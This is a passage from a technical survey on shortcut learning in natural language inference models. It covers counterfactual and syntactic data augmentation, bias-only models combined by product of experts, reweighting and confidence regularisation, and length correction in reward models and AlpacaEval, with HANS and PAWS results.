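A person can also write examples instead of waiting for a system to find them. A *counterfactual edit* changes an existing example just enough to change its correct label. Suppose the premise and hypothesis are both "The lawyer saw the actor", so the premise entails the hypothesis. Swapping the two nouns in the hypothesis gives "The actor saw the lawyer", which the premise does not entail. Word overlap is complete in both cases, so a model cannot get both labels right from overlap alone. Han and Tsvetkov mention work by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton that uses such edits to balance training data.

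In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used a script instead of human writers to swap the subject and object of sentences. The script took a MultiNLI hypothesis such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", used it as a new premise, and paired it with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". It labelled every pair as not entailed. Some pairs were unnatural, and some labels were wrong. For example, "The buyer met the seller" does entail "The seller met the buyer".

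They added 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs to the MultiNLI training set and trained BERT 15 times on each enlarged set. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. The table shows average accuracy on HANS in per cent. The figures for ordinary BERT come from the earlier 100 runs.

| HANS pairs | Ordinary BERT | 101 swaps | 405 swaps | 1,215 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, not entailed | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
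| – subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| – relative clauses | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| – passives | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Constituent, not entailed | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Overlap, entailed | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Subsequence, entailed | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |

About 400 pairs, or 0.1% of the size of the training set, produced most of the gain. People could write that many by hand. BERT also improved on constructions that the swaps did not contain, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" paired with "The banker called the tourists". This is further evidence that BERT had learned some of the relevant grammar but was not using it.

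The gain carried over much less to the subsequence and constituent heuristics, although one subsequence construction improved from 2% to 50%. This construction includes pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". Passives remained difficult, perhaps because BERT had not learned enough about them in pretraining.

The model also became worse at recognising entailment, as expected when all the added pairs had high overlap and the label "not entailed". A mixture of 405 swaps and passive sentences, with some passives labelled "entailed" and others "not entailed", harmed this ability less. With the mixture, accuracy was 92% on entailed overlap pairs and 64% on non-entailed ones. The average was 78%, compared with 74% for the same number of swaps alone.

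The choice of edit matters. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label did not help, so disrupting word order in the training examples was not enough to teach BERT to use it.

### The same examples fit several rules

A corrected example tells the model what the answer is, but not why. Suppose a person wants a model to stop treating overlap as evidence of entailment. With the premise "The lawyer saw the actor", the person writes two hypotheses:

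| Hypothesis | Correct label | Words also in the premise | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor saw the lawyer. | Not entailed | 5 of 5 | 5 words |
| Someone who works in law saw a performer. | Entailed | 1 of 8 | 8 words |

The person means that the model should work out who saw whom. But the two examples differ in both overlap and length, so two other rules fit them equally well. One is to answer "not entailed" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The other is to answer "not entailed" whenever the hypothesis has fewer than six words. New hypotheses for the same premise separate the three rules:

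| New hypothesis | Who saw whom | Overlap rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saw the actor. | Entailed | Not entailed | Not entailed |
| An attorney saw a performer. | Entailed | Entailed | Not entailed |
| A performer saw someone who works in law. | Not entailed | Entailed | Entailed |

Adding the top row to the feedback would eliminate both unwanted rules but leave another, answering "not entailed" only when the shared words change order. That rule fits all three examples but fails on the bottom row.

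More examples reduce the problem without ending it. A set of $n$ labelled examples requires only that the model's rule $f$ satisfy

$$f(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

For any text outside a finite set of examples, some rules that fit all the examples give one label and others give another. So no finite set of examples can express a shortcut in the strict sense of identifying its cue on every input. The model learns whichever of the fitting rules training favours, and the original training favoured a shortcut.

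BERT has made this kind of mistake. After training on HANS-like examples, it improved much more on short comparisons than on long ones, and it learned to label passive premises as not entailing the hypothesis even when they did.

The best protection is to change one thing at a time. A swap keeps the words and the length the same, so neither overlap nor length can explain why the original and the swapped version have different labels. The person still has to think of length to know to keep it fixed.

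Han and Tsvetkov tested a deliberately ambiguous dataset, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set). The correct label depends on a grammatical property, but the order of "the" and "a" predicts the same label in 99.7% of the 5,000 training sentences, leaving only about 15 that show word order is the wrong rule. Word order alone would give 66.7% accuracy on the test sentences. Ordinary BERT scored 75.3%, so it had not learned from the 15 exceptions to rely on the grammar.

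Their remedy, influence tuning, adds a label for the cue. For a training example $z$, it selects $k$ others with the same correct label and the same value of the cue, $A_1, \dots, A_k$, and $k$ with the same correct label but a different value of the cue, $B_1, \dots, B_k$. If the cue does not matter to the model, both groups should influence the prediction for $z$ equally. Training therefore alternates between the ordinary loss and

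$$J = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{I}(A_i, z) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{I}(B_i, z)\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a simpler measure of influence that leaves out the Hessian and compares only the directions of the two gradients.

This raised accuracy on MSGS to 88.2%. Adversarial training, which penalises a model for representing the cue at all, reached 83.4%. In another task, length was the correct basis for the label and an inserted first word was the shortcut. Influence tuning raised accuracy there from 76.0% to 80.5%, while removing the inserted word from the data gave 85.0%.

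The cue labels specify which difference the model should ignore, which the examples alone do not. People do not need to label everything. With cue labels for 250 of the MSGS sentences, accuracy averaged 81.7%, excluding runs that failed to learn the training data. For overlap or length, a short program could label the whole dataset.

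## Bias-only models built from a named shortcut

Suppose a developer knows that an NLI model relies on word overlap. The developer can measure the overlap in every training pair and train a small classifier to predict the label from these measurements alone. This classifier is a *bias-only model*, deliberately limited to predicting the label through the shortcut. The full model, called the *main model*, then trains alongside it. The bias-only model already accounts for whatever overlap can predict, so the main model gains little by learning the same cue. People use only the main model after training.

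This is also a feedback language, in which a person chooses the bias-only model's inputs to say that whatever those inputs predict by themselves should not count as evidence. The person can name overlap, word order, length or a parse tree, because a program can compute any of them. They don't have to specify which label the cue favours or how strongly, because the bias-only model learns both from the training data. A rule or a plain-language patch, by contrast, had to ask for a particular label or score, and neither was right for overlap.

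### What goes into a bias-only model

Three 2019 papers presented versions of this method for NLI: *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer), *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang), and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson). In 2020, *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) used it for sentence length as well.

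| Source | Shortcut | Inputs of the bias-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Overlap | Whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise; whether all its words occur in the premise; the percentage that do; the average and the largest distance in meaning between a word and its closest match in the other sentence |
| Mahabadi and colleagues | Overlap and grammar | Whether all hypothesis words occur in the premise; whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of it; whether the hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree; the number of shared words divided by the length of the premise; the similarity of BERT's representations of the two sentences |
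| He and colleagues | Overlap, negation and length | The shared words; the words that only the hypothesis contains; Jaccard similarity (shared words as a fraction of all distinct words); whether "not" or "n't" occurs; the relative difference in length |
| Liu and colleagues | Length | The length of each sentence; the mean of the two lengths; their difference |

Mahabadi and colleagues included all three HANS heuristics in their inputs. For length, He and colleagues divided the difference between the two sentences' lengths by their sum. A 20-word premise and a 10-word hypothesis give 1/3.

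The main model still reads the complete text. He et al. argue that removing the cue from the text is not feasible, because the same words may carry meaning that the task needs. They see the fault in the relation between the cue and the label, and the method corrects that relation.

The inputs can also be much less specific. One bias-only model built by He and colleagues read only the hypothesis, and another received the words of both sentences without their order. The second classified 66.1% of the MultiNLI development set correctly. An unordered list of words conveys much of what two sentences mean, so some of that accuracy comes from doing the task, and the method will discourage the main model from learning that part too. At the other extreme, a length-only model trained by Liu and colleagues reached 41.3%, about six points more than always predicting the most frequent label.

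### Multiplying two predictions

The simplest way to combine the models is a *product of experts*, an older idea from Geoffrey Hinton. For each label $k$, let $b_k$ be the bias-only model's probability and $p_k$ the main model's. The combined probability is their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all labels add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{b_k\,p_k}{\sum_j b_j\,p_j}$$

Training minimises $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, and adjusts the main model to do so. Let $s_k$ be the main model's raw score for label $k$, before it turns its scores into probabilities. The gradient on that score is

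$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \hat{p}_k - \delta_{ky}$$

where $\delta_{ky}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct label and 0 otherwise. The more confident the combination already is in the correct answer, the less the main model changes.

Take a pair with complete overlap and only two labels. The bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, and the main model, which has not learned anything yet, gives it 0.5. The combined probability is

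$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

The table shows how hard training then pushes on the main model's score for entailment.

| Training | Correct label is entailment | Correct label is non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0.5 upward | 0.5 downward |
| With the bias-only model | 0.1 upward | 0.9 downward |

Now suppose the bias-only model's confidence is accurate, so 90 of every 100 such pairs are entailed. Training the main model alone gives a total push of 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40 towards entailment, and the model learns the shortcut. Training it with the bias-only model gives a total of 90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = 0. Overlap no longer pushes the main model in either direction, so it can learn only from other differences between these pairs.

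The ten exceptions now affect training as much as the ninety ordinary pairs. If the main model starts to detect that a subject and object have changed places, and lowers its probability of entailment to 0.1, the combined probability is still 0.5. The main model therefore still gets a push of 0.5, compared with only 0.1 if it were trained alone.

Mahabadi and colleagues point out the two limiting cases. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, training proceeds as usual.

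The product has a justification in probability theory, which Clark and colleagues spell out. Split an example into the shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$. If the two are independent once the label $c$ is known, then

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

The bias-only model supplies the fraction except for $p(c)$, which hardly matters when the labels are about equally common. The main model should then learn the remaining factor, the probability of the label given everything except the shortcut. But the independence assumption can easily be false. If the main model can detect when overlap is misleading, it has information about the shortcut that the formula does not account for.

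### Weights, mixtures and softer targets

Clark and colleagues also tried *reweighting*, a simpler method that multiplies the main model's loss on each example by $1 - b_y$. In the invented case, an entailed pair gets a weight of 0.1 and a non-entailed pair gets 0.9. The total push towards entailment is again zero at the start of training.

Mahabadi and colleagues raised this weight to a power $\gamma$, in a method they call debiased focal loss:

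$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - b_{i,y_i}\bigr)^{\gamma}\,\log p_{i,y_i}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, their usual setting, the weights become 0.01 and 0.81. The ten exceptions then have nine times the total weight of the ninety ordinary pairs, which trains the main model against predicting entailment whenever the overlap is high. That may help on a challenge set full of exceptions, but it goes beyond removing the model's reliance on the cue.

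To relax the independence assumption, Clark and colleagues let the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example. This is the *learned mixture*:

$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}\bigl(\log p_i + g(x_i)\log b_i\bigr)$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The function $g$, which training adjusts together with the main model, is never negative. At $g = 1$ the formula is the ordinary product, and at $g = 0$ the bias-only model drops out. That creates a loophole, because the main model can set $g$ to 0 and learn the shortcut itself, and Clark and colleagues found that it sometimes did. They closed the loophole with an extra term in the loss:

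$$R = w\,H\bigl(\text{softmax}(g(x_i)\log b_i)\bigr), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. Suppose the bias-only model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.10 at $g = 0$, 0.64 at $g = 1$ and 0.16 at $g = 2$, so the penalty is largest at $g = 0$, where the bias-only model is switched off. Somebody has to choose the weight $w$, which scales the penalty.

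All of these methods reduce what the main model learns from the examples that the shortcut solves. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted to keep those examples in use. Their method, *confidence regularisation*, lowers the confidence that the main model should have in them:

1. Train an ordinary model of the same type, the teacher, and record its probabilities $t_k$ for every training example.
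2. Train a bias-only model and record $\beta = b_y$, its probability for the correct label.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities, more strongly the higher $\beta$ is:

$$S_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

4. Train the main model to reproduce the flattened probabilities $S_k$ in place of the original labels.

Suppose the teacher gives entailment 0.98 and non-entailment 0.02. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the target for entailment falls to about 0.60. The main model should still choose entailment, but without much confidence. If the bias-only model is wrong about the pair and $\beta$ is 0.1, the target is 0.97, almost unchanged.

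### Shortcuts that the researchers planted

It is easier to compare these methods when the shortcut is known exactly. Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis and gave the bias-only model only that token. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Indicator:** the token matches the label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder:** the token matches the label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one of the three labels.
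- **Dependent:** the token is usually reliable, and another token at the end of the hypothesis reveals when it is not.

The token at the start was random in the test data. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network similar to ESIM. The last row shows its accuracy when the token is random in training too.

| Method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
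| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixture | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned mixture with entropy term | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| No shortcut in the training data | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Reweighting did little to counter the excluder. The bias-only model could narrow the answer down to two labels, so it gave the correct one a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, and all the weights were nearly equal.

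The product of experts worked poorly on the dependent shortcut. When the end token marked the start token as unreliable, the main model assigned an average probability of only 22.5% to the label the start token indicated, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. It had learned to cancel the bias-only model's mistakes during training and kept doing so after that model was removed. The learned mixture avoided this problem, assigning the label 34.5%. It set $g$ to almost exactly 0 when the start token was unreliable and to about 1.9 otherwise.

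He and colleagues ran a similar test on SNLI, but their bias-only model read the whole hypothesis, to imitate a developer who has only a rough idea of where the shortcut is. They varied the share of training examples in which the planted words gave away the label. At 90%, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with data without the shortcut. The product of experts lost about 5 points at most. When the planted words gave away every label, the accuracy of all methods fell to chance. In that case, the bias-only model predicts every training example perfectly, and the main model has nothing to learn from.

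### Results on HANS

The table shows percentage accuracy on HANS and then on MultiNLI for real overlap. The co-attention model is the recurrent network from the planted-shortcut experiment.

| Method | Clark and colleagues, co-attention, 2019 | Clark and colleagues, BERT, 2019 | Mahabadi and colleagues, BERT, 2019 | Utama and colleagues, BERT, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.6 / 78.7 | 62.4 / 84.2 | 61.9 / 84.5 | 61.1 / 84.6 |
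| Reweighting | 52.9 / 77.0 | 69.2 / 83.5 | – | – |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | – | – | 69.3 / 84.0 | – |
| Product of experts | 53.7 / 76.6 | 67.9 / 83.0 | 66.3 / 84.2 | 69.2 / 83.0 |
| Learned mixture | 51.7 / 78.1 | 64.0 / 84.3 | – | – |
| Learned mixture with entropy term | 53.4 / 74.5 | 66.2 / 84.0 | – | 64.9 / – |
| Confidence regularisation | – | – | – | 69.1 / 84.7 |

For BERT, the better methods gain about seven points on HANS and lose at most two on MultiNLI, where confidence regularisation loses none. The learned mixture was the weakest of the methods on HANS, despite being the strongest on planted shortcuts. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between training runs on HANS and suspected that the more complicated methods made them larger.

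Utama and colleagues found that the product of experts loses accuracy on MultiNLI largely on examples that the bias-only model can solve, because the main model receives little training on them. Putting the bias-only model back after training restored the accuracy on MultiNLI, but also the failures on HANS.

The averages don't show where the gains on HANS come from. Clark and colleagues report their BERT results separately for each heuristic, and the table lists accuracy on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs.

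| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96 / 49 | 100 / 8 | 99 / 22 |
| Reweighting | 68 / 77 | 84 / 45 | 81 / 60 |
| Product of experts | 54 / 81 | 69 / 63 | 71 / 69 |
| Learned mixture with entropy term | 92 / 65 | 98 / 13 | 98 / 30 |

On the overlap pairs, reweighting left BERT's average accuracy over the two labels at about 73%, the same as with ordinary training, because it lost as many correct answers on entailed pairs as it gained on non-entailed pairs. The product of experts lowered the average to about 67%. Both methods' better HANS scores come entirely from the subsequence and constituent pairs. Utama and colleagues found the same pattern with confidence regularisation, which raised BERT's accuracy only from 72.4% to 73.3% on overlap pairs, but from 52.7% to 66.5% on subsequence pairs and from 57.9% to 67.2% on constituent pairs.

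Only the learned mixture with the entropy term clearly helped on overlap, averaging about 78%. Clark and colleagues chose its penalty weight by looking at the HANS results, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. In an experiment by Min, McCoy and colleagues, a mix of about 400 swapped and passive sentences brought BERT to the same 78%, so for this heuristic a few hundred examples did as well as a bias-only model.

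A model also needs something better to rely on than the shortcut. He et al. applied the product of experts to the Decomposable Attention model, which has no information about word order. The resulting model predicted "non-entailment" more often on the HANS overlap pairs but became less accurate on the entailed ones. Its accuracy on MultiNLI also fell from 72.2% to 58.8%. With the same bias-only model, BERT's accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 81.7%.

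He and colleagues also tried deleting every training example that the bias-only model classified correctly. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI then dropped to 51.7%. On HANS, its earlier bias reversed, and it labeled nearly all the entailed pairs as non-entailed. Gradual correction worked better than deleting the examples.

Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on human highlights, which raised its accuracy by 1.6 points on HANS and 0.8 on SNLI-hard. Debiased focal loss raised accuracy by 7.4 points on HANS and, with a bias-only model that saw only the hypothesis, by 2.5 on SNLI-hard. The comparison is rough because the training data and starting error rates differed. On the ordinary SNLI test, the highlights improved accuracy slightly, while the focal loss reduced it by about a point.

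Mahabadi and colleagues tested whether their main models had moved away from the shortcut by comparing which examples were difficult for the main and bias-only models. After debiasing, the main model's errors had less in common with the bias-only model's. This is evidence only about the model's answers, and its internal representations may still contain the shortcut. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) argues that debiasing can make the shortcut easier to extract.

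### When most of the data fit the shortcut

Only a small part of MultiNLI has extreme overlap. The problem is much worse in Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Utama and colleagues found that a bias-only model with overlap features correctly classified almost 80% of the Quora training examples. It classified 53% of them correctly with a probability above 0.8, compared with 12% for MultiNLI.

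The matching challenge set is PAWS, in which the two questions in each pair share nearly all their words but usually differ in meaning. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Method | Quora, duplicates | Quora, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
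| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Neither result is satisfactory. Training with the product of experts made the model recognise many more non-duplicates but miss a quarter of the duplicates it used to find. Confidence regularisation produced a smaller gain on non-duplicates and a smaller loss on duplicates, but here it did reduce accuracy on the original data. Utama and colleagues explain that too few examples were free of the shortcut, so most of the flattened targets were close to even odds and the model learned little from them.

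Adding 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data improved results considerably. Confidence regularisation then reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, against 71.6% for ordinary BERT with the same additions. The added examples showed the model how to handle pairs with misleading word overlap, while the bias-only model kept the rest of the training data from outweighing them.

### Ruling out the shortcut completely

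A main model that trains with a bias-only model usually keeps some preference for the shortcut. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, used a stricter method in which the person names part of the input, $B$, that should not predict the label. For overlap, $B$ consists of the words that both sentences contain. A language model learns to generate the rest of the input, $R$, from $B$ and a label $y$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

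$$p(y \mid B, R) = \frac{p(R \mid y, B)\,p(y \mid B)}{\sum_{y'} p(R \mid y', B)\,p(y' \mid B)}$$

The term $p(y \mid B)$ is the shortcut's prediction. The researchers set it to the same value for every label, so the shared words alone cannot favour any label.

The guarantee held in practice. An ordinary classifier based on BART, another pretrained model, scored 86.4% on the full MultiNLI development set and 79.7% on the harder examples, which are those that a model given only the shared words got wrong. The new model scored 63.7% and 65.6%, so it no longer benefited from the shortcut. However, it was less accurate than the ordinary classifier even on the harder examples. Predicting all the missing words is much harder than choosing one of three labels, and most of what the model learns in doing so is irrelevant to the label.

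This language is also narrower because the named part must be a set of words from the text, which rules out length.

### A correction for one shortcut can worsen another

Liu and colleagues took the bias-only model for overlap from Clark and colleagues and built two of their own, one for the hypothesis alone and one for length. They tested each resulting BERT model on challenge sets for all three shortcuts. The table gives the median accuracy over three runs, in per cent, with reweighting first and the product of experts second.

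| Test | Ordinary BERT | Aimed at overlap | Aimed at the hypothesis alone | Aimed at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 / 71.0 | 65.7 / 63.8 | 56.9 / 59.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 70.9 / 71.4 | 72.6 / 71.8 | 72.6 / 72.3 |
| MultiNLI pairs that contradict word cues | 73.9 | 70.6 / 70.1 | 74.7 / 73.0 | 75.2 / 73.3 |
| Pairs with mismatched lengths | 82.2 | 82.3 / 81.7 | 81.6 / 81.1 | 82.6 / 82.7 |
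| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 / 82.8 | 84.3 / 83.3 | 80.3 / 80.9 |

The overlap correction worked on HANS but made BERT more susceptible to cues in single words. This makes sense when one easy cue stops being useful and another remains.

The length correction had the most discouraging results. It gained half a point on the length test but lost about three points of accuracy on MultiNLI and four to seven on HANS. Ordinary BERT had scored almost as well on mismatched lengths as on normal pairs, so there was hardly any length shortcut to remove. Length slightly predicts the label in MultiNLI, but a model does not always use a cue that is present in the data, as Ravuru and Srivastava found for single words. A developer should confirm that the model relies on a cue before correcting for it.

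Correcting for several shortcuts at once gave mixed results. Mahabadi and colleagues multiplied the main model's probabilities by those of two bias-only models, one for the hypothesis and one for overlap and grammar. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on HANS and by 1.1 on hard MultiNLI examples, close to what each correction achieved separately. Liu and colleagues did the same with three bias-only models, including the one for length, and the HANS score fell to 61.5%, below ordinary BERT. Multiplying the three example weights instead gave 54.6%. The length model probably caused the drop, since it lowered the HANS score on its own.

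Liu and colleagues succeeded by training three main models, one per shortcut, and combining their predictions. The combination reached 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MultiNLI. But they did not compare it with a combination of three ordinary BERT models, and combining models often improves accuracy by itself.

A correction that targets the right shortcut may still fail on a different test of that shortcut. He et al. gave their handcrafted bias-only model features for overlap, negation and length. They then tested BERT on pairs in which meaningless additions such as "true is true" reduce the overlap between the sentences. A model that relies on overlap will wrongly reject entailed pairs here, the opposite of its error on HANS. With the correction, BERT's F1 score for entailment fell from 19.2 to 15.0. He et al. suggest that the added phrases also disturb the model in other ways.

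### Correcting for length in chatbot training and testing

Length is a more serious problem in reward models than in NLI, and there the method takes a convenient form. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, used a product of experts to separate a reward model's judgment from length. For two answers to the same prompt, multiplying the experts' probabilities amounts to adding their scores. In a simplified version, with $R$ as the main reward model and $B$ as a bias-only model that sees only the length $\ell$ of an answer,

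$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) + B(\ell_1) - B(\ell_2)\right]}}$$

After training, the developer drops $B$ and uses $R$ to train the chatbot.

This method can correct even a small imbalance. In the WebGPT data that Singhal and colleagues studied, people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. If the bias-only model gives the longer answer a probability of 0.557, the total initial push towards longer answers over 1,000 pairs is 557 × 0.443 − 443 × 0.557 = 0, compared with 57 in ordinary training. This correction removes the push towards length but does not make quality easier to learn.

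The method is least useful when length and quality go together. In the data that Yang and colleagues collected from lawyers, the document written to a higher standard was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. A length-only model could pick the better document almost every time, which would leave a main model with almost nothing to learn. Whichever formula is used, the bias-only model accounts for everything that goes with length, including useful detail. Separating length from quality requires data in which the two vary separately.

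Evaluations of chatbots use the same idea. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline, and developers could raise their win rate by making the answers longer. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, left the judge alone and corrected the score. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the procedure, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preferences from the instruction, the chatbot and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified notation,

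$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1 - P(\text{win})} = \underbrace{a}_{\text{chatbot}} + \underbrace{c}_{\text{instruction}} + \underbrace{d}_{\text{length difference}}$$

The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero, as though both answers were equally long. If a chatbot's advantage consists only of a length term of 0.4, its win rate is about 60% before the correction and 50% after it. Adding terms inside a logistic regression is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the model is also a product of experts from which the developer discards the length expert.

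According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The voters may themselves prefer longer answers, so the closer agreement does not prove that all of the length effect in AlpacaEval was an error.

Later work has moved the correction to other stages. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies it while a trained reward model is in use. Correction at any stage can go too far, as it apparently did in several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

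### Who has to name the shortcut?

A bias-only model is arguably not really feedback. A worker who looked at highlighted words could object to "Posting" in seconds, but a developer building a bias-only model has to know the shortcut already and write code to measure it, and explanations of predictions play no part. The overlap features in these studies came from published analyses of NLI models, not from using the method. Clark et al. and He et al. both list reducing this dependence on prior knowledge as future work.

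The objection is right about the published experiments, but the method can work with fairly vague knowledge of the shortcut. The hypothesis-only model corrected for planted words that nobody had specified. A person who suspects that an NLI model ignores the premise can hide the premise from the bias-only model, without finding out which words give the answer away. Overlap requires slightly more knowledge, but the percentage of shared words takes one line of code to compute, and the bias-only model learns how much overlap predicts entailment. A rule requires more, because whoever writes it has to choose a threshold.

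A person could also name the shortcut after seeing an explanation. For example, a list of influential training pairs whose sentences share most of their words could lead them to suspect overlap. They could then choose "overlap" from a menu of features that a developer had prepared, alongside "length", "position" and "word order", without writing any code. None of these studies built such a menu, so whether people would pick the right entry is an open question. A wrong choice could be harmful, as the length correction for BERT was.

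Checking the result is harder to delegate. On data like the training data, successful and unsuccessful corrections both usually cause a small loss of accuracy, so someone needs examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer to tell them apart. It is tempting to use the same examples for tuning. Mahabadi and colleagues gained another 2.7 points on HANS by choosing $\gamma$ according to the HANS results, but lost more than a point on MultiNLI. A developer correcting a newly discovered shortcut will usually have to write such a test set because none exists.

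## Debiasing without naming the shortcut, and what debiasing leaves behind

Bias-only models built from overlap, length or negation features require someone to know the shortcut already. Two papers from 2020 removed this requirement by using a deliberately weak model. It takes the full text as input, like the main model, but is trained on too few examples or has too few parameters to learn the task well. If shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, the weak model should learn mostly shortcuts.

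A person who uses this method gives very general feedback, roughly "distrust whatever is easy to learn". This covers overlap, word order and length without naming them, but also every part of the task that is easy to learn.

### Too few examples or too few parameters

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a copy of BERT on only 2,000 MNLI examples, with three passes over them, and recorded its probabilities for the remaining training examples. They then used these probabilities in place of the bias-only model's in reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularisation.

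They chose the sample size and the number of passes without looking at HANS. The small-sample model had to label 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly and give more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9, because the debiasing methods depend on these probabilities. After a single pass over 5,000 examples, most of BERT's predictions had a probability of around 0.4, barely above the 0.33 expected from a random guess, which would have given nearly all examples the same weight.

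A small-sample model also solves many examples that an overlap model cannot, so the main model learns less from the data. To offset this, Utama and colleagues gradually weakened the small-sample model's influence, a step they call annealing. With $b_k$ as its probability for label $k$, they used

$$b_k^{(\alpha)} = \frac{b_k^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,\alpha}}$$

and lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.8 during training. This changes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. When they lowered $\alpha$ all the way to 0 in a test on duplicate questions, the main model went back to the shortcut, even though it saw the examples at full weight only near the end.

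Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the bias-only model instead. They used TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. They trained it on all of MNLI, and it reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT. They then combined the two models with a product of experts. In a second version, they added the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 so that the main model would not lose too much of what TinyBERT had learned.

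### Results beside those for a named shortcut

On HANS, the small-sample model did about as well as a bias-only model designed for overlap. The table shows accuracy in per cent; ordinary BERT scored 61.5%.

| Method | Bias-only model for overlap | Small-sample model | Small-sample model with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
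| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

Debiasing lowered accuracy on ordinary data. With the product of experts, accuracy on MNLI was 83.0% when the bias-only model used overlap features and 80.7% when it was the small-sample model. Annealing raised the latter figure to 81.9%.

The contrast was sharper for duplicate questions, where overlap is enough to classify most of the training data. Ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 17.6 on the non-duplicates in PAWS. The product of experts raised this to 61.2 with overlap features and to 69.4 with a small-sample model. But on the duplicates in the original Quora data, the score fell from 87.9 to 84.3 with overlap features and to 77.4 with the small-sample model.

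Sanh and colleagues report HANS accuracy separately for the two labels, and the results for TinyBERT look similar.

| Training of BERT | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| Product of experts, overlap features (Clark and colleagues) | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| The same, with the ordinary loss added | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

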